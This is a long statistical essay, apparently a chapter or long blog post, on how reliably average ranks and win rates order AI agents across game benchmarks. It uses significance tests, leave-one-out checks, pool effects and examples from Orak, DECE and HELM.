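For a larger pool, imagine $k$ agents that are equally good, in the sense that every finishing order is equally likely in every game. Suppose also that there are no ties and that the games are independent. An agent's rank in one game is then equally likely to be any number from 1 to $k$, which gives it a variance of $(k^2-1)/12$. The ranks in a game always have the same total, so when one agent moves up, the others move down on average. This makes the covariance between the ranks of two agents $-(k+1)/12$. The difference between their ranks in one game has variance

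$$2\cdot\frac{k^2-1}{12} + 2\cdot\frac{k+1}{12} = \frac{k(k+1)}{6}.$$

Averaging over $N$ independent games divides the variance by $N$, so the standard deviation of the difference between two average ranks is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}.$$

For 10 agents and five games this is about 1.9 places. Halving it takes four times as many games.

That figure applies to two agents picked in advance. Readers of a ranking usually look at the top and the bottom, where luck has been most extreme. If ten equal agents play five games, the expected gap between the best and worst average ranks is about four places. A leader at 3.4 and a last-placed agent at 7.6 are therefore what one should expect even if all the agents are equally good.

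### Testing the whole table

The Friedman test compares the spread of the average ranks with the spread that luck alone would produce. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommended it for comparing several learning algorithms on several data sets, which is the same problem with data sets in place of games. The statistic is

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bar\rho_i^{\,2} - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

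The bracket is the sum of the squared distances between the average ranks and the middle rank, $(k+1)/2$. If all agents are equal, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. Demšar's rule of thumb is that this works for more than 10 data sets and more than five algorithms. He prefers a corrected version, because the original is too cautious:

$$F_F = \frac{(N-1)\,\chi^2_F}{N(k-1)-\chi^2_F}.$$

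Smaller tables need exact critical values, such as those in the University of York's *Upper Critical Values for the Friedman Test*. With three agents and two games, no result can be significant at the 5% level. With three games, the critical value is 6.0, the largest value the statistic can take, so a result is significant only if the agents finish in the same order in all three games.

On midranks, the *Orak* table gives $\chi^2_F = 107.5$, far above the critical value of 23.7 for 15 models, so the models clearly differ. But a large statistic is easy to get when the pool includes a model as weak as Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 0.0 in eight of the 12 games. If we rank only the six strongest models against one another, the statistic is 5.8, below the critical value of 11.1. The 12 games therefore provide no good evidence that Gemini-2.5-pro, GPT-5, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude-3.7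 differ in overall strength.

### Which agents differ from which

A significant Friedman test shows only that some agents differ. To find out which, Demšar uses the Nemenyi test. Two agents differ significantly if the gap between their average ranks is at least the critical difference,

$$CD = q_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}.$$

The square root is the noise derived above. For two agents, the multiplier $q_\alpha$ at the 5% level is the familiar 1.96. It is larger for bigger pools, because 10 agents form 45 pairs, and the widest of 45 gaps can be large by luck alone. Demšar's table of multipliers stops at 10 agents, where the value is 3.16. For 15, one can interpolate in the table of the Studentized range (the distribution of the largest gap among several means) in Abdi and Williams (2010), *Newman-Keuls Test and Tukey Test*. It has 4.74 for 14 groups and 4.85 for 16, so about 4.80 for 15,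 and dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives 3.39. Here are the resulting critical differences, in places:

| Agents | 5 games | 12 games | 30 games | 100 games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 9.6 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

With 10 agents and five games, two average ranks must differ by 6.1 places, when the largest possible difference is nine.

*Orak*, with 15 models and 12 games, has a critical difference of about 6.2 places. Gemini-2.5-pro and GPT-5 share the best average rank, 3.54, so only models with an average rank of about 9.7 or worse differ significantly from them. Only the six smallest open models do. GPT-4o-mini, at 9.21, just misses the threshold. Of the 105 pairs of models, 32 differ significantly, and none of those pairs is between two of the top nine models. The benchmark would need about 460 games for a one-place gap between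 two of 15 models to be significant.

The Friedman test can also find a significant difference overall when the Nemenyi test finds none between any two competitors. Demšar compared four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 data sets and got average ranks of 1.96, 2.00, 2.89 and 3.14. The corrected Friedman statistic was significant, at 3.69 against a critical value of 2.85. But the gap between the best and worst versions was 1.18, less than the Nemenyi critical difference of 1.25, so the data support the conclusion that some versions differ without showing which ones.

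### Five games cannot reach the usual standard

There are simpler tests for comparing only two agents. The sign test counts the games that each agent wins and computes the p-value, which is the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the margins. It ranks the games by the size of the difference between the two agents and gives more weight to larger differences. It therefore finds real differences more often, but unlike the sign test, it requires judging whether a lead in chess is larger than a lead in poker.

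With five games, neither test can produce a significant two-sided result. If A wins all five, the p-value is the chance that five coins all land the same way, heads or tails:

$$p = 2\times 0.5^5 = 0.0625.$$

GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, uses the same coin argument to explain why four pairs of measurements can never give a Wilcoxon p-value below 0.125. For the same reason, the table in Durham University's *Values for the Wilcoxon signed-rank Test* has no 5% critical value for a sample of five. Demšar's table for the sign test lists five wins out of five as significant at 5%, but the exact p-value is 0.0625. The table appears to rest on an approximation that gives a slightly low p-value here.

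A one-sided test would give a p-value of 0.031, but it is legitimate only if somebody predicted the winner beforehand. Running each game more times doesn't help, because the sample in these tests consists of games, and a thousand runs of each would still leave a sample of five. Extra runs could show that A is better at those five games, but that is a narrower claim than saying A is better in general.

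Six wins out of six give p = 0.031, which is significant at the 0.05 level for a single comparison but not after correction for several. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, compared two software set-ups for the model Qwen3.8-Max in six matched scenarios of the board game Splendor. One set-up did better in all six, but correcting for the study's four comparisons of this kind raised the p-value to 0.125. Zhang and colleagues treat the result as a reason to repeat the experiment.

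### What the tests assume, and whether they are too cautious

The tests assume that the games are independent, which is doubtful when a benchmark contains several similar ones. Demšar also requires enough runs on each data set to make the scores reliable, because the formulas have no separate term for variation between runs. The critical difference is calculated as if all the agents were equal, so it assumes the same amount of noise for every pair.

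Ties need a correction. Tied agents share a midrank, so their ranks spread out less than the formula supposes, and luck moves the averages less. The documentation of a statistics package, PMCMRplus' *kwAllPairsNemenyiTest*, gives a correction factor for a version of the test that ranks all observations together. The counterpart for ranks within games is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum (t^3 - t)}{N(k^3-k)},$$

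where $t$ is the number of agents in a tie (here counting all of them) and the sum runs over all the ties in all the games. An eight-way tie adds 504 to the sum, while a two-way tie adds only 6. The noise variance shrinks by the factor $C$, which is 0.94 for *Orak*. That lowers the critical difference from 6.2 places to 6.0. GPT-4o-mini is 5.67 places behind the leaders, so they still differ significantly from only six rivals.

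García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*, call the Nemenyi test "very conservative" and warn that it may find no differences in most experiments. As they describe it, the test divides the 5% error allowance equally among all the pairs. Holm's procedure is less strict. It tests the most significant of $m$ pairs against $0.05/m$, the next against $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first pair that fails. Other procedures also use the fact that if A and B differ, C cannot be equal to both. García and Herrera compared four methods on the same results from five algorithms and 30 data sets. Of the 10 pairs of algorithms, Nemenyi's test separated four, Holm's procedure five, Shaffer's six and Bergmann and Hommel's eight.

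*Orak* gives some support to this criticism. Gemini-2.5-pro outscored GPT-4o-mini in 11 of the 12 games, and a sign test on this pair alone gives p = 0.006. But nobody chose this pair in advance, and multiplying by the 105 possible pairs raises the p-value to 0.67. Holm's procedure doesn't separate the two models either, because the gap in their average ranks has a p-value of 0.0019 and the threshold at that point in the sequence is about 0.0007.

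The assumption of equal noise also makes the test conservative at the top of this table. The difference between the ranks of Gemini-2.5-pro and GPT-5 varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 3.35, so their average difference has a standard error of 0.97, compared with the 1.83 used in the formula. The smaller error doesn't help to rank these two, because their average ranks are equal, but a threshold of 6.2 places is probably too strict for strong models with fairly steady results.

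Asking a narrower question helps more than changing the procedure. A developer who wants to know only whether one new agent beats its rivals makes $k-1$ comparisons instead of the $k(k-1)/2$ needed to compare every pair. If Gemini-2.5-pro had been chosen beforehand as that agent, the threshold would have been about 5.3 places, and Gemini-2.5-pro would have differed significantly from GPT-4o-mini.

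Demšar warns against counting only the wins that are significant within a single data set. He imagines an algorithm that beats another on all of a thousand data sets, each time by an insignificant margin. Luck cannot plausibly explain all of those wins, even though it could explain any one of them. The same objection applies to treating scores within noise of each other as tied, which can hide small leads that recur in many games.

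### One game can decide first place

A simpler check, which needs no probability theory, is to remove one game and average the ranks again. The ranks in the other games stay the same, so only the averages change. Here are the results for the top four models in *Orak*, using midranks, with the leader in bold.

| Game removed | Gemini-2.5-pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
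| None | **3.54** | **3.54** | 3.75 | 4.04 |
| Street Fighter III | **2.64** | 3.14 | 3.82 | 4.27 |
| Super Mario | 3.77 | **3.23** | 3.82 | 4.23 |
| Ace Attorney | **3.32** | 3.41 | 3.91 | 4.32 |
| Her Story | 3.68 | 3.77 | **3.64** | 4.05 |
| Pokémon Red | 3.68 | 3.77 | 3.64 | **3.36** |
| Darkest Dungeon | 3.77 | **3.59** | 3.91 | 3.86 |
| Minecraft | 3.68 | **3.50** | 3.64 | 4.23 |
| Stardew Valley | **3.50** | 3.77 | 3.91 | 3.95 |
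| StarCraft II | 3.73 | **3.27** | 3.95 | 3.82 |
| Slay the Spire | 3.77 | **3.68** | 3.73 | 3.91 |
| Baba Is You | 3.64 | 3.77 | **3.32** | 4.18 |
| 2048 | **3.32** | 3.59 | 3.73 | 4.32 |

If Park and colleagues had left out one game and used only 11, any of the four models could have come first, depending on which game they dropped. Gemini-2.5-pro shares 13th place in Street Fighter III, and without that game it leads GPT-5 by half a place. Without Super Mario, GPT-5 leads by slightly more than half a place. GPT-4o comes first without Baba Is You, and o3-mini comes first without Pokémon Red.

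Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, quantifies this check with the breakdown point, the smallest share of tasks whose removal would reverse the order of two models. Oh considers the order fragile if that share is 20% or less. He also checks whether the model with the better mean score wins more than 60% of the tasks, and whether its lead is more than negligible relative to the variation between tasks. On 10 public leaderboards, more than half of the comparisons between top models failed at least one of these checks. Oh uses mean scores, but the breakdown point works equally well for average ranks. In *Orak*, for example, GPT-4o is behind both leaders, but removing one of the 12 games (8%) puts it ahead of both.

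### Few runs add more noise

The calculations above treat the scores as exact, but GPT-5's score of 25 ± 50 in StarCraft II comes from only one win in four matches. The 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 1% to 81%.

Suppose GPT-5's true win rate in such matches is 25%. The table below gives the probability of each result in four matches and the resulting average rank if every other score stayed as published.

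| Wins out of 4 | Probability | Rank in StarCraft II | GPT-5's average rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 32% | 11 | 3.92 |
| 1 | 42% | 6.5 | 3.54 |
| 2 | 21% | 5 | 3.42 |
| 3 | 5% | 3.5 | 3.29 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 2 | 3.17 |

Although its skill is the same in every row, GPT-5 would have come third overall with no wins, behind Gemini-2.5-pro and GPT-4o. With two or more wins, which has a probability of 26%, it would have led the table outright.

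Noise of this kind also biases the average ranks towards the middle, because it can only move the best agent in a game down and the worst agent up. This makes the agents look more alike than they are.

To see whether more runs or more games would help most, split the noise into two parts. Let $\sigma_G^2$ be the variance of an agent's advantage from game to game and $\sigma_R^2$ the variance from run to run. With $N$ games and $R$ runs of each, the average advantage has variance

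$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_G^2 + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{R}\right).$$

This holds for scores on a common scale, and roughly for ranks. More runs reduce only the second term, while more games reduce both. If the two variances are equal, going from four runs to eight in each of 12 games cuts the total by 10%. Spreading the original 48 runs over 24 games, with two runs each, cuts it by 40%. Connecting an agent to another game may cost far more than rerunning an old one. But a benchmark that aims to measure general skill and has hundreds of runs in each of five games should have spent more of its money on adding games.

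### How far games disagree in practice

The equal-agents model is a worst case, because real agents differ in strength and a strong agent tends to be strong in many games. Zhang and colleagues measured how much strength carries over between games using DECE, an arena of 10 Eurogames, which are strategy board games about building up resources and competing for limited opportunities. They ran 480 three-player matches among 12 agents, built from nine models and four kinds of surrounding software. Each agent played 12 matches of each game, four from each seat. Its score was its win rate against its opponents, with ties counted as half a win.

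They then left out one game at a time, ranked the agents by their average score in the other nine, and compared this ranking with the one from the left-out game. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1. Tau averaged 0.664 over the 10 games, ranging from 0.49 for Splendor to 0.86 for Carcassonne. The nine-game ranking put 83.9% of pairs in the same order as the left-out game. With 12 agents there are 66 pairs, so it typically got about 11 wrong.

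Part of this disagreement was luck. Zhang and colleagues split each game's 48 matches at random into two halves and ranked the agents on each half. The mean tau between the two rankings was 0.469, and in Splendor it was 0.18. The other nine games thus predicted the Splendor ranking better than one half of the Splendor matches predicted the other. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since each half contains only 24 matches, but it shows that 12 matches per agent are too few to rank 12 agents well in a single game. In Ark Nova, the two halves agreed more with each other (0.69) than the game did with the other nine (0.60), which suggests that it rewards some skills the others don't.

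Some disagreements between games are too large and regular to be luck alone. GPT-5.6-Terra ranked second to fourth in Century, Brass and Ark Nova, but seventh to 11th in Azul, Harmonies and Carcassonne. Its overall score of 50.2% looks like that of a mediocre all-rounder. At the top, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 75.6% with one kind of software and 75.4% with another, and resampling the matches gave a 95% interval of −8.6 to 9.3 points for the difference. Even that interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of games, because it treats the 10 games as fixed. All 10 are Eurogames, so a benchmark that mixes chess, poker and platform games may well show less agreement.

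### How many tasks a stable ranking needs

Few game benchmarks have enough games to test directly how the number of games affects an average rank, but other fields have larger collections of tasks. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) ranks 10 models by their average rank across 22 tasks, which involve classifying brain signals measured with light. It also compares rankings from random subsets of the tasks with the full ranking. With five tasks, the median correlation was 0.92, but 95% of the correlations fell between 0.67 and 0.99, so the ranking depended heavily on which tasks were drawn. These correlations overstate the agreement because each subset is part of the full set. With five tasks, a median of two of the 45 pairs of models differed significantly, compared with 15 pairs with all 22 tasks.

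In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) used 690 data sets to compare seven algorithms for spotting unusual data points. They measured rank instability, the standard deviation of an algorithm's rank across different versions of the benchmark, averaged over the algorithms. A typical value was 0.34 places, which matters because the average ranks of all seven algorithms lay between 3.37 and 4.88. Five of the seven came first in more than 10% of the versions, and for any competitive algorithm, trying at most eight random versions was enough to find one in which it won.

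Klüttermann and colleagues recommend at least 200 data sets, which reduced the instability to about 0.2. For seven equal algorithms, the variance formula predicts 0.14 from the choice of 200 data sets alone. Much of the rest probably comes from the algorithms' settings, which mattered a great deal in the study. Random seeds hardly mattered, because luck in single runs averages out over so many data sets, though it doesn't over 12 games with three runs each.

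These algorithms were close in strength, and fewer than 200 tasks can separate agents that differ more. The 12 games in *Orak* were enough to show that GPT-5 is better than Llama-3.2-1B, but too few to rank GPT-5 against Gemini-2.5-pro, and agents competing for first place are usually about that close.

### More games of the same kind

All these calculations promise that noise shrinks as games are added, and that promise depends on independence. Suppose that A's advantage over B in one game is above its general level. If the same tends to be true in the other games, with a correlation of $r$ between any two, the variance of the average advantage is

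$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\bigl[1+(N-1)r\bigr].$$

If every pair of games has correlation $r$, a benchmark of $N$ games is equivalent to only $N/[1+(N-1)r]$ independent games. With a correlation of 0.2, 12 games are equivalent to 3.75 independent ones and 100 games to 4.8, and adding more games can never raise the figure above five.

DECE shows how this could mislead. In four of its games, players place pieces on a board and can see everything their opponents hold. Qwen3.8-Max, with its maker's own software, leads those four with an average of 84.9%. In the other six games it averages 60.4%, and GPT-5.6-Sol with the Codex software leads with 79.2%. Across all 10, GPT-5.6-Sol with the OpenCode software comes first. A benchmark of 40 games like the first four would probably put Qwen3.8-Max first with high statistical confidence, and would be a poor guide to performance in Eurogames generally.

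Oh raises a related objection to the idea that more tasks will settle a ranking. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, his checks failed about as often with all 57 as with random subsets of seven. He concludes that adding tasks doesn't make a ranking more stable when the tasks are alike. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because his checks measure proportions, such as the share of tasks won. A model that wins 55% of the tasks will fail the 60% threshold however many tasks there are, even though enough independent tasks would establish that it wins more than half. His result does show that adding tasks doesn't turn a narrow or patchy lead into a broad one.

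Similar results across games may reflect general ability, which the benchmark is meant to measure, or a narrow skill that those games happen to share. Designers can't tell which from the scores alone, so they have to judge by what the games demand. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a study of 16 AI systems on a large collection of agent benchmarks, found that a single underlying factor explained 67.1% of the variation in the systems' scores across benchmarks, but only 32.0% across individual tasks. Some of that difference is expected because averaging many tasks reduces noise, but the study attributes it to distinct abilities that benchmark averages hide. Within each benchmark, it selects informative tasks whose results correlate with one another at less than 0.7.

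Genres are only a rough guide to which games are alike. Super Mario and Street Fighter III are the two action games in *Orak*, yet Gemini-2.5-pro comes first in one and shares 13th place in the other. Earlier agents' results are better evidence. If two games ranked those agents almost identically and seem to require the same skills, replacing one with a different kind of game will add more information than keeping both. If both stay, averaging their results before combining them with the rest stops the shared skill from counting twice. Designers should make these choices before the agents they want to rank have played, because in a table as close as *Orak*'s, choosing the games afterwards can determine which agent comes first.

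## How the choice of competitors changes the order

In a table as close as *Orak*'s, the choice of competitors can also determine which agent comes first. An agent's rank in a game depends on how many others finish above it, so it depends on the whole pool of agents being compared. Adding or removing a third agent can make two others swap places in the overall ranking, even if neither plays another game.

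Adding a competitor can reverse the order of two agents ranked by average rank. In a five-game example, agent A beats agent B in the first three games and loses to B in the last two, so A leads with an average rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Agent C then joins, finishing below both in the first three games and between B and A in the last two. A's average worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, which puts B ahead of A even though their results against each other haven't changed.

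| Pool | Agent | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| A and B | B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| A, B and C | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| A, B and C | B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| A, B and C | C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 |

Before C joins, A leads B with an average rank of 1.4 to 1.6. After C joins, B leads A with 1.6 to 1.8, though no score of A or B has changed. C places between them in the two games that B won, which widens the gap in those games from one rank to two. In the three games that A won, C places last, so the gap stays at one rank.

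### What a third agent contributes

Let $w_j(A,C)$ be 1 if A beats C in game $j$, ½ if they tie and 0 if A loses. On midranks, the number of places by which A is ahead of B in that game is

$$\rho_{Bj}-\rho_{Aj} = \bigl[w_j(A,B)-w_j(B,A)\bigr] + \sum_{C}\bigl[w_j(A,C)-w_j(B,C)\bigr],$$

where the sum runs over all the other agents. The first bracket is the direct result between A and B. Each other agent adds a place to the gap if it finishes between them, half a place if it ties with one of them, and nothing if it finishes above both or below both.

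An agent that loses to both A and B in every game does not change their order, and neither does one that always beats both. If A beats B in every game, no choice of competitors can give B the better average rank, but if B wins even one game, some pool of competitors will. For example, if A wins 11 games out of 12, adding 11 agents puts B ahead if they all finish between the two in the game B wins and below both in the others. Such a pool is unlikely to arise by accident, but in a close contest one ordinary competitor can be enough to reverse the order.

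The number of places between two agents depends on which other agents entered. If many finish between them, the gap in their scores is probably large, but only by the standards of that field. In Slay the Spire, Gemini-2.5-pro climbed about twice as many floors as GPT-5 but ranked only one place higher, because no other model finished between them. In Street Fighter III, GPT-5 scored 19.5 to Gemini-2.5-pro's 13.3 and ranked 5.5 places higher, because four models scored 16.7 and a fifth tied with Gemini-2.5-pro.

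### Removing one model from Orak

With all 15 models included, Gemini-2.5-pro and GPT-5 tie, each with ranks that add up to 42.5 over the 12 games. If they were the only two models, GPT-5 would lead with an average rank of 1.42 to Gemini-2.5-pro's 1.58, because it has the higher score in seven games and Gemini-2.5-pro in five. They tie in the full pool because GPT-5 loses 25.5 places in total to the other 13 models and Gemini-2.5-pro loses 23.5, which offsets GPT-5's two-place lead between the two of them.

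Removing any one of the other 13 models gives these rank totals (lower is better):

| Model removed | Gemini-2.5-pro | GPT-5 | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.5 | 42.5 | Level |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42.5 | 42.5 | Level |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, Minitron-8B, Qwen-2.5-72B or GPT-4o-mini | 41.5 | 41.5 | Level |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.5 | 38.5 | Level |
| Minitron-4B or Qwen-2.5-7B | 41.5 | 42.5 | Gemini-2.5-pro |
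| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0 | 41.5 | GPT-5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.5 | 40.5 | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.0 | 37.5 | GPT-5 |
| Claude-3.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 | GPT-5 |
| o3-mini | 38.5 | 37.0 | GPT-5 |

Llama-3.2-3B is one of the weakest models in the table, but it scored 31.8 in Super Mario, just above GPT-5's 31.6, and tied with Gemini-2.5-pro in Street Fighter III. Removing it moves GPT-5 up a full place and Gemini-2.5-pro up only half a place, so GPT-5 leads. Minitron-4B affects the order of the two leaders only in Street Fighter III, where its score of 16.7 falls between theirs. Without it, Gemini-2.5-pro moves up a place and leads. Removing o3-mini has the largest effect: GPT-5 leads by 1.5 places in total, and Gemini-2.5-pro falls to third behind GPT-4o, which has a total of 38.0.

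Even retesting a weak model can decide first place. With the reflection software, Llama-3.2-3B scored 30.0 instead of 13.3 in Street Fighter III. If Park and colleagues had published that score, Llama-3.2-3B would have finished above both leaders in that game. GPT-5 would have dropped another place and Gemini-2.5-pro another half place. Gemini-2.5-pro would then have led by 43.0 to 43.5.

Reasonable choices about which agents to include can also change the order. The six smallest open models score zero in four of the games, so a designer might well leave them out. Gemini-2.5-pro would then lead GPT-5, with an average rank of 3.17 against 3.29.

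### Copies and weaker versions

Adding a copy of a model already in the pool has the opposite effect from removing that model. A second model with Minitron-4B's scores would put GPT-5 ahead, and a second Llama-3.2-3B would put Gemini-2.5-pro ahead. Near-copies are common because developers release models in several sizes and researchers like to test all of them.

A developer can also benefit from entering weaker versions of its own model. Suppose Google had entered a second Gemini that scored slightly less than Gemini-2.5-pro in every game. In the five games where Gemini-2.5-pro beats GPT-5, the new model would finish between them and push GPT-5 down a place. In the other seven, it would finish below both and leave their ranks unchanged. GPT-5's average rank would worsen from 3.54 to 3.96, while Gemini-2.5-pro's would stay the same. Each further version would widen Gemini-2.5-pro's lead over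 GPT-5 by another 0.42 places.

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, describe the same effect in research papers, and credit an anonymous reviewer with the example. A researcher who proposes a new algorithm often tests several simplified variants of it alongside one established rival. The variants show which parts of the algorithm matter, but they also inflate its lead over the rival, even if the researcher doesn't intend this. Unlike some voting methods, average rank isn't designed to ignore copies.

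### Average ranks from different pools

Average ranks from different papers or dates are not comparable, even for the same agent with the same scores. Besides their main table of 15 models, Park and colleagues published a comparison of five models on six of the games, with each model entered once with text alone and once with text and images. GPT-4o's text-only scores are the same in both tables. On those six games, its average rank improves from 3.25 among the 15 models to 2.9 among the 10 entries, but its mean win rate, calculated from the same results, falls from 84% to 79%. The smaller pool has fewer entries that could finish above GPT-4o, but also fewer weak ones for it to beat.

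Pools also change over time. When a new model beats all the old ones in every game, each old model's average rank worsens by one place and their order stays the same. But a new model with mixed results can reorder the old ones.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found such reversals in 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects, using HELM's results. They ranked 15 older language models on accuracy, speed and length of output, and averaged the three ranks. In high-school world history, Claude-3-Opus came third, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Then they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude-3-Opus dropped to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Reversals would probably be less common in a benchmark of a dozen games. With only three rankings to average, a change of one place in one ranking moves the average by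 a third of a place. The metrics they chose also conflict, as fast models are often less accurate.

### Significance tests inherit the problem

Under a test based on average ranks, such as the Nemenyi test, whether the difference between two agents is significant can depend on which other agents are in the pool. Benavoli and colleagues give three examples, two constructed and one real.

In the first example, algorithms A and B compete on 20 data sets. On ten of them B scores 80 and A scores 50, and on the other ten the scores are reversed. They perform equally well overall, so a sign test or Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 1. Now add C, D and E. On the ten data sets where B wins, all three finish between B and A, so B is four places ahead. Where A wins, none of them finishes in between, so A is only one place ahead. The average ranks become 2.5 for B and 4.0 for A. This gap of 1.5 exceeds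 the critical difference of about 1.4, so B is significantly better according to the test.

The second example shows the opposite error. B is better than A and beats it on about 86% of data sets, while C, D and E are far better than both. C, D and E almost never finish between A and B, so they don't help determine which of the two is better. But they raise the number of algorithms from two to five, which makes the critical difference $\sqrt5$ times as large. On 20 data sets, B needs 15 wins over A to pass the sign test but all 20 to pass the rank-based test. The sign test detects the difference 94% of the time and the rank-based test less than 5% of the time.

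The third example uses the accuracy of seven real classifiers on 54 data sets. Benavoli and colleagues compared two of them, naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes, in each of the ten possible pools of four that include both. The difference between the two was significant in seven pools and not significant in the other three. The Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.0002 for this pair, whichever other classifiers are in the pool.

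Benavoli and colleagues add that when all the algorithms but one are equally good, the rank-based test can have more than a 5% chance of finding a false difference among the equal ones. Statisticians have pointed out the dependence on the pool since the 1960s, but according to Benavoli and colleagues, most textbooks ignore it.

To fix this, they recommend testing each pair of algorithms with the sign test or the Wilcoxon test, which use only the results of those two algorithms, and then correcting for the number of pairs. They consider Bayesian versions of these tests better still. However, the Wilcoxon test requires the differences between the two algorithms to be distributed symmetrically.

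Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the result for a pair of agents depend partly on the other competitors again. *Recent Trends in the Use of Statistical Tests* (2020), a review of how researchers compare optimisation algorithms, notes that differences are harder to find in competitions with many entrants because the correction is larger. Gemini-2.5-pro's sign-test result against GPT-4o-mini in *Orak* (p = 0.006) would still be significant after correction in a pool of four models, which has six pairs, but not in a pool of five, which has 10. With this simple correction, only the size of the pool matters. With Holm's procedure, the other agents' results matter too, because the threshold for a pair depends on how many other pairs have smaller p-values.

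Pairwise tests are still the better choice for a claim about two agents, because a rank-based test only measures whether their average positions in a particular pool differ by more than chance would explain. In the first example, B's average position is better than A's, but this doesn't show that B is the better algorithm.

### Why HELM stopped using win rates

A mean win rate depends on the pool of competitors, just as an average rank does. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford's HELM project, describes a leaderboard of about 30 models, with tests ranging from school mathematics to translation. The leaderboard scored some answers by exact match and others by their overlap with a reference text. Liang and colleagues considered a plain average, which is easy to understand, but judged that "averaging different metrics is also dubious semantically". They chose the mean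 win rate instead, and acknowledged that it can't be interpreted without knowing the full set of models. That set contained several families, including three sizes each of Llama 2, Luminous and J2.

*Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2023), which used HELM as its test case, called the mean win rate "unreliable and gameable". *HELM Lite* came out a few months later, but Stanford CRFM did not switch to mean scores until HELM Capabilities in March 2025, citing the win rate's dependence on the pool of models and the sensitivity of ranks to small variations in scores. Averaging was also easier on the new leaderboard because it had only five tests. Four were already scored from 0 to 1, and CRFM rescaled the fifth, which had been scored from 1 to 10. Later leaderboards, such as CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), also report mean scores.

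Changing the rule can make a visible difference. In September 2025, CRFM published scores for 11 models on five tests of long documents. The mean scores below are CRFM's, and the average ranks are midranks calculated from the same results.

| Model | Mean score | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 4.0 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 4.3 |
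| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 3.8 |

GPT-4.1 is first by both mean score and average rank. GPT-4.1 mini is second by mean score and fifth by average rank, and Llama 4 Maverick is the reverse. Maverick beats GPT-4.1 mini in three of the five tests, but two of those leads are tiny, 0.161 to 0.160 and 0.215 to 0.208. Those two leads give it three places. Each test had only 100 questions, so leads this small are well within noise, and they illustrate the sensitivity that CRFM cited. GPT-4.1 mini's lead of 0.011 in mean score could also be luck.

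A model's mean score stays the same whichever other models take part. But mean scores only work for benchmarks whose scores share a sensible scale. HELM could choose tests that do, while game benchmarks usually have to rescale their scores first.

### When dependence on the pool is acceptable

Sometimes people want to know an agent's relative standing. A competition has to award its prizes among the agents that entered, and a developer may want to know how a new model compares with its competitors. *HUMAINE*, a leaderboard of 27 language models, scores each model by the number of points it could expect from playing every other model once, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The maximum is 26, which makes it clear that the score is relative to this pool.

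When the pool of competitors is fixed, ranks are harder than mean scores to manipulate by training on the test. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top, assuming that training on a task puts the model first in it. On MMLU, with 22 models, the median was 44.5 of the 57 subjects under mean win rate and 16 under the mean score. On another suite, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the medians were 22 and 13 tasks. These figures assume fixed competitors, so they don't cover manipulation by entering extra models.

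A benchmark can keep new agents from affecting one another's results by fixing a panel of reference agents, publishing their scores in every game, and ranking each new agent only against the panel. Results from different years are then comparable as long as the games and the panel stay the same. The panel should include agents of varied strength, but only one from each family.

The choice of panel can still change which agent ranks first. With the six smallest open models in *Orak* as the panel, GPT-5 has a win rate of 95.8% and Gemini-2.5-pro 93.8%. With the other seven models as the panel, Gemini-2.5-pro leads by 77.4% to 73.2%. A difference in score between two agents counts for more when several panel members score between them. Designers should therefore choose the panel before they know how the new agents score, and publish the full score table so that others can try a different panel.

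## Rescaling the scores instead of ranking them

Researchers can avoid ranks altogether by comparing each score with reference values for its game. Score normalisation takes a low reference score $L_j$ and a high one $H_j$ for game $j$, and converts the score $x_{ij}$ of agent $i$ to

$$z_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij}-L_j}{H_j-L_j}.$$

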